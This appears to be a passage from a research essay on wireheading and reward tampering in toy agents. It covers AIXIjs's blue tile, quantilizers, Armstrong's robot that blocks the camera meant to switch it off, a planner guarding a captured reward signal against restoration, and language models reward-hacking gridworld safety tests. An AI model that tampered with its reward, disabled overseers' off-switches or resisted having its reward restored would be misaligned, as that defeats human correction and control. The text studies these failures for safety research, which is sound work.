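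A separate measure of success would distinguish cleaning the lens from stepping on the blue tile. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) give each test environment a performance function that the agent never observes. Cleaning the lens would raise both the reward and this hidden measure, whereas stepping on the blue tile would raise only the reward. Majha and colleagues suggest using these environments in future work with AIXI approximations written in Python, though their own definition doesn't refer to the designer's goal.

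Another problem is that the policies must differ in *every* non-simple environment. In a maze where the blue tile sets all later rewards to −100, an agent that understood the tile would avoid it and otherwise behave like a dualistic agent. Under a literal reading of the definition, this one environment would show that the agent isn't wirehead-vulnerable, even if it took the ordinary blue tile every time. Requiring a difference in at least one environment would fix this, but the definition would still count cleaning the lens as wireheading.

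The definition also excludes some cases that most researchers would include. Majha and colleagues say that an agent does not wirehead if its actions affect only the state. AIXI would therefore not be wireheading if it forced its programmers to hold down the reward button, because the programmers and the button are part of the state. The blue tile is hard to classify for the same reason. In AIXIjs, the agent can only move or wait, and the program changes the reward based only on where the agent is standing. Whether AIξ counts as partially embedded depends on whether one draws the arrow to the reward function from the agent's move or from the square it reaches.

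## Comparison experiments with exact planners and model-free learners

In AIXIjs, AIξ maximizes reward using a short horizon, a few hundred simulated futures and a map supplied by the programmer. We can't tell from its runs alone how much of its behavior comes from the goal and how much from these shortcuts. Experiments with other agents help to separate the two. Some of these agents calculate the best choice exactly, others have no planner, and a few keep AIξ's planner but maximize something other than reward.

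### An exact reward maximizer

For their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter built a toy world small enough to solve exactly. It has 20 states, and the agent chooses only once, picking which state to go to. Each state combines one of five inner states, which describe the world, with one of four settings of the reward sensor. The sensor can report the reward correctly, reverse its sign, always report −3 or always report 3. Rewards are whole numbers from −3 to 3. The agent doesn't know what each state is really worth. It divides its belief among ten candidate utility functions, at first favoring the simpler ones.

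The reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor reports 3. It had only 20 expected values to compare, so neither a short horizon nor an unlucky sample could make it miss an option. A state with an accurate sensor could give the same expected reward only if the agent were certain that the state was worth 3. Once the sensor always reports 3, all five inner states give the same reward, so the agent is indifferent among them.

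This is a purer test of reward maximization than the blue tile, but it leaves out just as much. The agent didn't have to discover what each sensor setting does, because its model already specified that. It also acted only once, so it had no chance to be patient or to protect the distorted sensor afterwards.

### The consistency constraint

Everitt and Hutter compared this agent with a value learner, which treats reward as evidence about the true utility function. Their chess example shows that this change alone does not prevent wireheading. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth +1, while a neutral result is worth 0 either way. Under these beliefs, the expected value of losing is −1/3. But the agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. According to its learning rule, a reward of 1 after a loss proves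 that losing is good, so the agent values this plan at 1.

After observing any reward *r*, the value learner estimates that the state is worth exactly *r*, so it ranks actions just as the reward maximizer does.

The remedy is to restrict what the agent may do. For each state *s*, the agent makes two predictions. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the sensor will report *r*, and *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the state is truly worth *r*, given the agent's beliefs about the utility functions. The agent may take an action only if, for every state the action could lead to and every reward *r*,

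$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

An honest sensor satisfies this condition. A sensor stuck at 1 after a lost chess game does not, because a reward of 1 has a probability of 100% under *B* but only 1/3 under *C*. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering or know which states involve it.

The constraint removes the incentive because of a property of Bayes' rule. If the two predictions agree, the agent's average belief after seeing the reward must equal its belief beforehand:

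$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = C(u)$$

Here *u* is a utility function. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. No permitted action can be expected to push the agent toward a utility function that is easier to satisfy, and the value of an action *a* becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

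The reward no longer appears in the formula. In the chess example, losing is back to −1/3, so the agent tries not to lose.

In the toy world, the constraint usually left only states with accurate sensors. It usually ruled out even reversing the sign of the reward, because the agent's beliefs were not symmetrical. Both agents assign the same value to every action, so they differ only in which actions they may take. The unconstrained agent wireheads because of what it maximizes, and calculating exactly does not prevent it.

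To work out its beliefs about the utility functions, the value learner had to know two states where the sensor was certain to be accurate. Each state gave seven equations, one per possible reward, for ten unknown weights, so two well-chosen states were enough. The theorem covers only one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences as an open problem. The constraint also allows harmless tampering. For example, if every utility function values a state at 0, a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the constraint there.

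### Learners that have no planner

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) used AIXIjs for its comparison, but replaced AIXIjs's planning agents with agents that learn only from the squares they visit.

Their grid has 25 squares, of which one, two or four are goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. On one corrupt blue tile, the agent observes a reward of 1, but the true reward is 0. Empty squares give a reward of 0.1, and walking into a wall gives 0. Unlike the self-modification tile, the corrupt tile affects the reward only while the agent stands on it. It is also far less tempting, since its observed reward is only 11% higher than a goal tile's.

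The simplest learner uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-run reward for making move *a* on square *s*. After each move it adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *s′* is the square the agent reaches, α sets how fast it learns and γ, the discount factor, was 0.9. The agent doesn't simulate future moves. It makes the move with the highest estimate, except that it moves at random 10% of the time. Softmax Q-learning uses the same kind of table but gives every move some chance, with higher estimates making a move more likely. The experiment's code also offers SARSA, which updates the table using the move the agent actually makes next instead of the best one, but the paper gives no scores for it.

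A third kind of agent, the quantilizer, first wanders until it has visited every square. It then picks a random square from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold δ, goes there and stays.

The table shows average rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs. Each cell gives the observed reward first and the true reward second.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
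|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 / 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 / 0.38 | 0.93 / 0.59 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.94 / 0.13 | 0.93 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 / 0.05 | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.77 |

The two rewards differ only on the corrupt tile, by exactly 1, so the difference between their averages is the share of time the agent spent there. For Q-learning this is about 90%, nearly as much as the random moves allow. Extra goal tiles made no real difference, because a goal tile's reward of 0.9 is still less than the reward of 1 observed on the corrupt tile.

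The Q-learner was not told about the corrupt tile. It found the tile by walking onto it and came to prefer it because the observed reward there was higher. An agent can therefore settle on a corrupted reward without planning. But this learner had a million steps on 25 squares, an average of 40,000 per square, and it could always tell which square it was on.

In the usual AIXIjs maze, an agent sees only the neighboring walls, so many squares look identical to it. When Aslanides ran a Q-learner there for 200 steps, it rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative at the end. A learner that weak would probably miss a self-modification tile too, so good behavior in a short run would be very little evidence that it resists wireheading.

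### What random choice gained

With four goal tiles, the quantilizers observed about as much reward as Q-learning but earned roughly 70 to 80 times as much true reward. The reason is simple counting. Five squares reach the threshold and only one of them is corrupt, so the agent should choose an honest square four times out of five. With *n* goal tiles, its expected true reward is

$$0.9 \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

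or 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 for one, two and four goals. The results for two and four goals are fairly close to this.

The results for one goal don't fit the simple definition of a quantilizer. No square has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds select the same squares and should do equally well. But the quantilizers spent about 46%, 81% and 93% of their time on the corrupt tile. That spread is far too large to be chance over a hundred runs, so the program can't have followed the definition exactly. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold varied with the number of goals, but they don't explain why.

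The averages also don't show how uneven the outcomes are. A quantilizer that picks the corrupt tile stays there and earns no true reward, while one that picks a good tile earns 0.9 at every step. Random choice reduces the chance of the bad outcome but not its severity.

Softmax Q-learning also acts randomly, yet it spent more than half its time on the corrupt tile. It randomizes over moves, whereas the quantilizer randomizes over states to stay in. If nine of ten moves lead to a corrupt state and one leads to an honest state, a random move will usually lead to the corrupt one, while a quantilizer choosing between the two states is equally likely to pick either.

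Everitt and colleagues prove a limit on how much a quantilizer can lose. If *q* of the |*S*| states are corrupt and the agent sets its threshold to 1 − √(*q*/|*S*|), its average shortfall in true reward is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

The bound is about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt and 0.36 when one in 25 is. The proof assumes that at least half of the potentially corruptible states have a true reward of 0.5 or more. In the experiment, at least 20 of the 25 squares give a reward of only 0.1, so the bound doesn't apply.

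A quantilizer would also do badly with the original self-modification tile, because it has to visit every square before choosing one, and every square it visited after that tile would look equally good. The theory assumes that a given state always distorts reward in the same way, and the researchers list corruption that the agent can change, such as a delusion box, as an open problem.

The paper also makes the value learner's success look more fragile. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that uses reward only as evidence can do almost as badly as possible, even in an easy environment with few corrupt states. They imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives a high reward. The robot may suspect that this reward is false, but it could equally suspect the reward for baking cakes. It learns about each activity only while doing it, so it has nothing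 to check either reward against. The value learner in the 20-state world avoided this problem because it knew that two states had uncorrupted rewards.

### Agents that want information

Aslanides's three knowledge-seeking agents use the same planner and the same kind of model as AIξ, but their goals do not depend on reward. Two of them, Square and Shannon, seek observations to which their model assigns low probability. Shannon's utility for an observation *e* is −log ξ(*e*), where ξ is the agent's weighted mixture of candidate mazes. The third, the Kullback–Leibler agent, values only how much an observation reduces its uncertainty about which maze it is in.

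In the noise demonstration, a square next to the starting position produced random observations from a large set. The Square and Shannon agents moved onto it and stopped exploring. The Kullback–Leibler agent ignored the noise and explored the maze normally.

If the noisy square shows one of 256 patterns at random, the Shannon agent gets 8 bits of surprise for every step it stays there. Stepping onto a new square that has a 1 in 60 chance of holding the dispenser yields only about 0.1 bits on average. The Kullback–Leibler agent gets nothing from the noise, because every candidate maze predicts it equally well and Bayes' rule therefore leaves their weights unchanged.

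Square and Shannon weren't wireheading, since they altered nothing and their scores were accurate. Their designer had chosen a poor measure of learning, though it works when nothing in the environment is random. The difference between these agents and the Kullback–Leibler agent also appears in the ordinary maze, where the dispenser's payouts are random. With a model that treats each square separately, the Kullback–Leibler agent explored 99% of the maze in 200 steps, compared with 87% for Square and 73% for Shannon.

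Aslanides describes the self-modification tile only with a reward-seeking agent, and no published run appears to have given a knowledge-seeking agent access to it. Ring and Orseau's argument suggests that such an agent would not seek the tile. Stepping on it would remove the only clue to the dispenser's location, so a Kullback–Leibler agent that understood the tile should avoid it until it had found the dispenser. After that, the agent would wander at random and might step on the tile by accident. This should be easy to test, since AIXIjs already includes the agents and the tile.

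### Finding a trick by trial or by planning

In the examples so far, the agent only has to walk to a corrupted square. Stuart Armstrong's 2015 post *A toy model of the control problem* describes a trick that takes several steps in the right order. A robot on a small grid can push six blocks into a hole. Its designers want only one block in the hole, so a camera watching the bottom row switches the robot off as soon as it detects a block there.

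The robot receives a reward of 1 if a block is in the hole, but the noisy signal arrives with a probability of only 0.99 for one block and 0.9999 for two. The robot can therefore gain slightly by pushing one block in front of the camera and then putting the others in the hole. The gain is less than 0.01, so the plan is worthwhile only if the penalty for each step is tiny.

The robot disables the device that would stop it from collecting more reward, but it does not alter the reward signal, so this is not quite wireheading either. Disabling the device resembles guarding, although the robot has no captured signal to guard.

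The writer Gwern and a collaborator tried the problem with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network. One robot and six blocks can be arranged on the 35 squares in about 47 million ways, so a table would fill slowly. They also made the trick much more rewarding. Under the rules in Gwern's *DQN agent in toy control problem*, each block that reaches the hole has a separate 80% chance of earning a reward of 1.

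The network seemed to learn to push a block into the hole within 3,000 actions, and to push one into the bottom row first by 30,000. Gwern admits that it was hard to tell what the network was doing. Gwern's *AI Risk Demos* estimates that learning the camera trick takes perhaps 100,000 trials. These figures are impressions from watching a demo, and Gwern gives no count of runs. A commenter on a later post by Armstrong recalled that the intended behavior was optimal in an earlier demo, which is hard to reconcile with Gwern's written rules.

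A commenter on Armstrong's original post argued that somebody would notice the robot learning the wrong thing long before it had mastered the trick. Gwern answers that this depends on the kind of agent. A DQN has to find the whole sequence by chance and repeat it many times, but a tree search over a good model could find the plan without carrying out any part of it, so the first visible sign might be the finished trick.

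Gwern doesn't report any run of such a planner in the block world, but AIξ's walk to the blue tile is a simple case of the same thing. Gwern also points out that a planner whose model omits its human overseer can look safe and useful until somebody improves the model.

Armstrong later programmed a smaller version of the world, described in *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*, and solved it exactly for different planning depths. At depth 6, the robot pushes one box into the hole and the camera switches it off, as intended. At depth 17, it blocks the camera and then pushes in two boxes. By depth 20, it finds the most efficient plan and pushes in all the boxes. The rules and the robot's goal are the same at every depth, and the calculations involve no sampling. A short planning horizon is enough to make the robot appear to behave as intended, so tests that stopped at depth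 10 would not have revealed the problem.

*MONA* (2025) introduced Camera Dropbox, an open-source Google DeepMind environment based on Armstrong's world. Its agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. Value iteration, which calculates the long-run value of every state from the known rules, produces an agent that blocks the camera. *MONA* proposes training the agent on short-term reward plus an overseer's approval of each step, so that it gains nothing from a long scheme.

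*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the comparison and reports a reward-hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA with ideal approval. MONA shortens the horizon and also changes what the agent is rewarded for, so the drop to zero does not measure the effect of a short horizon alone.

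## Predicted behaviors that the demonstrations did not produce

In the published runs, AIξ never protected the reward signal it had captured, and it never had to work out where its reward came from. Theorists expect an ideal agent to do both. The runs aren't evidence against these predictions, because the mazes gave the agent no chance to do either. But even if a maze had contained a threat to the signal, the agent probably wouldn't have protected it with the usual six-step search.

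### Why the agent idles

Once AIξ has stepped on the blue tile, none of its five actions can change its reward. It also stops learning, because every candidate maze now predicts the same observations and rewards. If it hasn't found the dispenser by then, it will never learn where it is.

The mazes Aslanides designed can contain trap squares, the closest thing in AIXIjs to death, which hold the agent forever and give it −5 at every step. The blue tile replaces the routine that would have produced the −5, so an agent that walked into a trap after reaching the blue tile should still receive the maximum reward while stuck there.

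The three variants that Majha and colleagues added to Aslanides's tile have much the same effect, since each makes every square give the same reward. Neither they nor Aslanides mention a battery that could run down, an off switch, or a rival that could undo the change in rewards. Ring and Orseau argued that a reward maximizer behaves like a survival agent only when the environment can overwrite its program. The blue tile's maze contains no such danger, so the theory predicts that the agent will idle there.

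After tampering with their reward, Metoyer's learning agents ended their episodes with the task unsolved, which looks like the opposite of guarding. But their reward was a satiation signal with a capped total, so protecting it for longer would have gained them little. After the blue tile, every extra step is worth another nine quadrillion in reward. Metoyer's agents also weren't ideal reward maximizers, because solving the task was the best policy at every setting Metoyer checked.

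### How AIXI represents its own death

A threat matters to an agent only if its model says what happens when the reward stops. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that AIXI's model already contains something like this. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output at some point, so the probabilities it gives to all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying on that step:

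$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_e \xi(e \mid h, a)$$

An agent that receives no percept can't act again, because its policy only specifies what to do after a percept. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent maximizing expected reward treats this kind of death exactly like a state that it can never leave and where the reward is always 0, even if nobody programs that value in.

The approximations lose this feature because their probabilities leave no shortfall. Each candidate maze in AIXIjs always returns a percept, so its probabilities add up to 1, as do the chances of a 0 and a 1 in a context tree. To make either agent avoid an interruption, an experimenter would have to add one to the environment and, for AIXIjs, also give the agent a model that includes it.

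AIξ avoids permanent losses when it has a suitable model. Aslanides once made it believe that the squares next to its starting corner were very probably traps. They were ordinary squares, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation, losing 1 point per step to avoid a risk of losing 5 per step forever. This was self-protection by an agent that had not captured its reward.

Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's preferences, but here it can, because the value of death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues proved that AIμ, which knows its environment, avoids certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, but acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in its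 own way.

The reward range would also affect guarding. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, an agent that had captured its reward signal would receive 0 forever, and death would have the same value. The agent would have no reason to resist being switched off, but it would still have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the original signal, because that would bring back the negative rewards.

### When guarding is worth the cost

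Guarding a captured reward signal usually means giving up reward now to get more later, so whether an agent does it depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. For example, an agent might have captured a signal that gives it a reward of 1 per step, with a 1% chance at each step that the signal ends for good just before the agent receives its reward. The agent can remove this risk by spending two steps on it, during which it receives no reward.

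If it ignores the danger, it collects the reward at step *k* with probability 0.99*ᵏ*. Over *m* steps that adds up to

$$V_{\text{stay}} = 99\,(1 - 0.99^m)$$

If it guards, the signal has a 0.99² = 0.9801 chance of lasting through the two unpaid steps. After that, the remaining *m* − 2 steps all pay:

$$V_{\text{guard}} = 0.9801\,(m - 2)$$

| Planning horizon (m) | Value of guarding | Value of staying |
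|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.92 | 5.79 |
| 12 | 9.80 | 11.25 |
| 22 | 19.60 | 19.64 |
| 23 | 20.58 | 20.43 |
| 50 | 47.04 | 39.10 |
| 100 | 96.05 | 62.76 |

Guarding earns the agent more reward than idling only at horizons of 23 steps or more. An agent with the usual horizon of 6 would ignore the danger, even with a perfect model of it and unlimited simulations. It would sit idle and look the same as an agent in a maze with no threat.

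A larger reward doesn't make the agent more likely to guard. The blue tile's enormous reward can draw the agent away from a dispenser because the dispenser's reward is much smaller. But when the agent decides whether to guard, it compares the captured reward with itself, so multiplying that reward by a quadrillion scales both options equally and leaves the choice unchanged.

If the agent has a horizon of 6 steps and guarding the reward signal takes two steps without reward, guarding is the better choice only when the chance of losing the signal is between about 38% and 55% per step. Below that range, the danger is too small to justify giving up a third of the horizon. Above it, the signal probably won't last until the guarding is finished, so the agent does better to collect what reward it can.

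The discount factor of 0.99 that Aslanides used only moves the threshold from 23 steps to 24. With the same discount and no limit on the horizon, guarding would be worth about 96 and staying about 50, so the short search removes the motive to guard, not the discount.

Other kinds of discounting might matter more. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues added several to AIXIjs and tested them in the chain environment, where the agent can take 4 points now or work for six steps toward 1,000. One was hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *cd*. AIμ worked for the large reward when *c* was below 1.8 and took the small one when *c* was higher. At exactly 1.8 it procrastinated, planning at every step to take the small reward once more and then work for the large one, which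 it never did.

An agent like that could put off guarding in the same way, always planning to deal with the threat on the next step. Lamont and colleagues also tried power discounting, which makes an agent more patient as it gets older. Their agent took the small reward at first and later switched to the large one. Such an agent could idle at first and begin guarding later, if it searched far enough ahead to find the benefit.

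### A test that would fit AIXIjs

Extending the horizon is practical. In the worst case, the running time of AIXIjs grows in proportion to the horizon, so a horizon of 24 steps would take about four times as long as one of 6. A desktop computer that ran 20 steps per second at the shorter horizon would run about five at the longer one. I would set the horizon well above the threshold, because the two plans differ by only 0.15 points at 23 steps, and telling them apart reliably would take thousands of simulations of each. At 50 steps the gap is almost 8 points, and a few dozen simulations of each should be enough.

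It would take less compute to keep the horizon at 6 and make guarding easier. If one unpaid step removes the danger and the signal has a 20% chance of ending at each step, guarding is worth 4.0 and staying is worth 2.95.

The blue tile could start such a threat, and a second square could switch it off. The experimenter would also need runs with the second square but no threat. An agent that visited the square only when its reward was in danger would be guarding it, while one that visited equally often in both cases would just be wandering. Another starting point could be the safe interruptibility problem in Leike and colleagues' AI Safety Gridworlds, which tests whether an agent interferes with attempts to interrupt it. Africa and Ting still described empirical demonstrations of wireheading as limited in 2025, and there appears to be no published run in which an approximation of AIXI had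 a captured signal to defend.

### Survival as misleading evidence

In that test the agent would know about the danger from the start. An agent that had to learn about it would take each step it survived as evidence that its environment is safe, and it couldn't learn from its own death, the only event that would prove otherwise. Martin and colleagues identified this problem and proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the path it actually takes, even if the true chance never does.

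Surviving can greatly weaken an agent's incentive to guard. If the agent starts by giving equal weight to a world with the 1% danger per step and a world without it, surviving 100 steps lowers its belief in the danger to 27%. With a horizon of 100, guarding at once beats never guarding as long as that belief is above about 5.7%, so an agent that first got the chance to guard after 280 steps would not do so. Only about 6% of agents in the dangerous world would survive that long. With a horizon of 30, the agent must be at least 54% sure of the danger to guard, so it would not guard even at the start, when its belief is 50%.

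This applies to risks that the agent takes and survives. In a contrasting example from Martin and colleagues, an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe, so it can go on believing that the fall would kill it. An agent can learn from temporary interruptions because it is still there afterwards. If a supervisor occasionally disconnected the captured signal and then restored it, the agent would learn that the signal needed protection.

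Martin and colleagues warn that their agents are incomputable and that the computable agents people actually build may behave differently.

### Testing where reward comes from

The second missing behavior is the experiment that Cohen and colleagues expect an agent to run to find out whether its reward tracks the world or only the signal. No observation could have changed AIξ's beliefs about what the blue tile did, because its candidate mazes differed in the dispenser's location but apparently all gave the tile the same effect.

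Leaving the tile out of the candidates would not have made the test better. Every candidate would then have given zero probability to a reward of nine quadrillion, so if the agent had received one, it would have had to divide zero by zero to apply Bayes' rule.

The model class must contain at least two models that fit all the rewards so far but disagree about what tampering would do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes such a pair. In one model, the agent's reward is whatever number somebody enters at a certain keyboard. In the other, more benign model, wireheading earns little because it doesn't satisfy the operators. An ordinary Bayesian agent that took both models seriously would benefit from trying to wirehead, since it could then adjust its strategy to the result.

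AIXIjs could run a small version of this. For each possible dispenser location, the programmer would include two mazes, one where the blue tile sets all later rewards to 100 and one where it is an ordinary square. Let the agent be sitting on the dispenser, which pays 74.75 per step on average, with the tile next to it. If the tile works, stepping on it is worth 100*m*. If it doesn't, the agent pays 1 point, steps back, and has lost 75.75 points compared with staying. Trying the tile is therefore worthwhile if the agent's probability *p* that it works satisfies

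$$p > \frac{3}{m + 3}$$

With a horizon of 6, the threshold is a one in three chance, so an agent that gave the two versions equal weight should run the experiment. With a horizon of 100, a 3% chance would be enough. The most informative runs would be those where the tile did not work. An agent that left a working dispenser, stepped on the tile once and went straight back would be testing an explanation of its reward. No published run of AIξ has shown this behavior.

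An agent could have both models and still not try the tile. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* proposes an agent that judges each plan by the least favorable of the models it takes seriously. With a horizon of 6, this agent would value trying the tile at 372.75, the result if the tile is a dud, and staying on the dispenser at 448.5. It would never try the tile, so it would make a useful comparison.

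This would still only partly test the prediction, because the programmer would have written both explanations and the agent would only have to choose between them. AIXI starts with every computable explanation, including ones that no programmer has thought of.

The AIXIjs model that learns each square separately can't represent a change to the reward channel. If a tile made every square give a reward of 100, a single reward would raise the agent's estimated probability that its current square was a dispenser from 1/2 to 2/3, while the estimate for squares it hadn't visited would stay at 1/2. The agent would tend to stay where it had been rewarded, as though it had found an ordinary dispenser.

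### What context trees would have to experience

MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't need a programmer to list possible explanations, but it must observe a corrupted reward before it can reliably predict one. If an action has never been taken, a tree that keeps a separate count for it gives only the starting estimate of 1/2 that *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) describes. A tree that groups it with other actions predicts the reward those actions usually brought. Neither tree predicts that the untried action will fix the reward at its maximum.

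After one corrupted reward, the separate count gives another a probability of 75%. It takes 49 in a row to reach 99%.

The starting value of 1/2 could even make the agent appear to have worked out that tampering would increase its reward. A trained agent in the 4×4 Grid earns about 0.24 per step, so it may favor an untried action with an apparent 50% chance of a reward of 1. If that action happened to tamper with the reward, the agent might take it early. But it would favor an untried action that did nothing just as much, so an experimenter would need to include one to distinguish foresight from the effect of the starting value.

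The trees that Veness and colleagues use also have no counterpart to the box and the camera in Cohen's thought experiment, so the agent couldn't weigh the two rival explanations. If the agent's observations included the number on the box, a tree could learn that reward matches that number, but the agent would still have to learn from experience which actions changed the observation. It could end up covering the camera with a sheet of paper without ever considering that the number on the box might be what mattered.

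A second method of tampering would expose this difference. An agent that understood that its reward came from the camera could infer, after blocking the lens with a sheet of paper, that a screen held there would work too. In a context tree, using the screen is a different pattern of action bits whose count starts at zero. Unless the agent's observations happened to make the two cases look alike, it would have to discover that the screen works by trying it, as it did with the paper.

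## What a gridworld result implies for larger systems

People build small demonstrations for different reasons, and a run that serves one purpose may be useless for another. A single clear run is enough to prove that a behavior is possible. A run can show whether a program matches the theory only if the theory predicts something that a faulty program would get wrong. To find the conditions under which a behavior appears, a researcher has to change one thing at a time and count how often the behavior follows.

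The blue-tile run in AIXIjs shows that a program with a six-step search can give up its task for a reward signal it controls. It also tests whether the code behaves as the theory predicts, but the test is easy to pass because the tile's reward is so large. The AIXI runs are much weaker evidence about the conditions under which this happens, since Majha and colleagues published no success rates for their different mazes and horizons.

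*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* is an example of a search for conditions. The researchers told checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model (copies saved during training) to output one kind of number, while a hint in the prompt attached a reward to another kind. When they changed the wording, the model followed hints about a reward but not hints that called the same number a "cost" or a "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out in the prompt.

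### Four conditions

AIξ took the blue tile because it met four conditions, and the result carries over to a larger system only if that system meets them too.

| Condition | How AIXIjs meets it | Evidence needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: the system chooses actions by predicted reward | ρUCT ranks actions by predicted reward | Its choices change when its expectations about reward change |
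| Channel: its model represents where reward comes from | The agent's map includes the tile and its effect | It can predict what tampering would do to its reward |
| Reach: its search can find a way to tamper | The tile is a few steps away | A plan that it could both find and carry out |
| Payoff: tampering pays more than the task | The tile pays about 120 trillion times the dispenser's average | A comparison over the system's own horizon, including the cost of getting caught |

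AIXIjs meets all four conditions because the programmer chose the search, the map, and the tile's position and reward. For a larger system, we would need separate evidence that it meets each condition.

The conditions for wireheading are not independent, so multiplying separate probability guesses for them would be a mistake. A better world model helps a system both understand its reward channel and plan further ahead. It may also change the payoff from tampering, because an agent too weak to stop people from undoing its tampering may get more reward by doing its intended task until it becomes more capable.

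The conditions also don't cover every route to wireheading, since the Q-learner came to prefer the corrupt tile without any planner.

### Why test in small worlds?

Leike and colleagues chose gridworlds because they make learning easy and leave few other explanations for a failure. They also describe gridworlds as minimal safety checks, arguing that an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a ten-by-ten board is unlikely to behave safely in the real world, where testing is much harder.

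Leike and colleagues' tomato-watering environment is a small delusion box. The agent gets reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. Stepping on one square puts a bucket over the agent's head, which makes all the plants look watered. Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. Like the Q-learner on the corrupt tile, and unlike AIξ, they had to discover the trick through experience.

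Leike and colleagues ask how the agent was supposed to know that the bucket wasn't an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The agent couldn't have known this from the reward alone.

I think the argument for minimal safety checks needs one qualification. In the gridworld, the bucket is only a few steps away, while a real system might never reach the computer that calculates its reward. An agent that fails the test has no reason of its own to leave the reward signal alone, but the failure doesn't show that a larger version would have the opportunity to tamper with it.

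Passing a test is even weaker evidence. Leike and colleagues warn that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove there isn't one. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from running the same gridworlds as text with language models. In the off-switch test, where the agent should not disable its own interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the maximum hidden safety score, but it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the square, and when the environment shut it down, it concluded that it had picked up the item.

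A high reward can also make accidental behavior look deliberate. In the tomato environment, GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41. The prompts didn't explain what earned reward, and a model that wandered onto the bucket now and then could produce a similar gap.

The training runs are easier to interpret. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the observed reward in four of the environments. In one of these, taking a shortcut lowers the observed reward by 30 points only if a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score by 30. The untrained models scored near the floor, with no gap between observed reward and hidden score. After training, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The supervisor is away half the time, so a model that always takes the shortcut when unsupervised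 would show an average gap of 15. This is exploitation of a bad reward rule rather than wireheading, but it shows that training on reward can produce such exploitation.

### Does training on reward produce a reward seeker?

*Reward is not the optimization target* challenges the planning condition. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. Training selects for behavior that earns a lot of reward, but if the goal in a maze is the only red object, it selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether the agent is pursuing reward or red objects.

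Turner makes the same point by putting the trash-collecting robot in a blue room. He asks why people worry that training will reinforce the thought "this will lead to reward" but not the thought "this will lead to the wall being blue".

This is a good reason not to assume that every system trained with reward plans to get more of it, but it doesn't apply to explicit reward planners such as AIξ. A reply in the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* adds the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Its search selects moves by their estimated value plus a bonus for exploration, much as ρUCT does. AlphaZero also shows that planning isn't enough for wireheading, because its model contains the rules of the game and no legal move changes how the program counts a win.

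Another reply in the discussion argues that knowing the training method isn't enough to tell whether a system meets the planning condition either. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network that has learned to pull the left lever will keep pulling it after the reward moves to the right one. A network that remembers its recent rewards can instead learn, through the same kind of training, to try the other lever after a few failures. It switches without any further training, so it has learned a procedure for following the reward. Researchers therefore have to test the trained system itself.

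In the follow-up *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward optimization spontaneously.

### A planner with little to gain

Metoyer's 2026 study includes an exact planner that could tamper with its reward. The reward comes from relieving needs, such as a need to pick up objects. The agent has three needs, which start at 0.5 and grow slowly. Its total drive, *D*, is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 0.75. The reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls:

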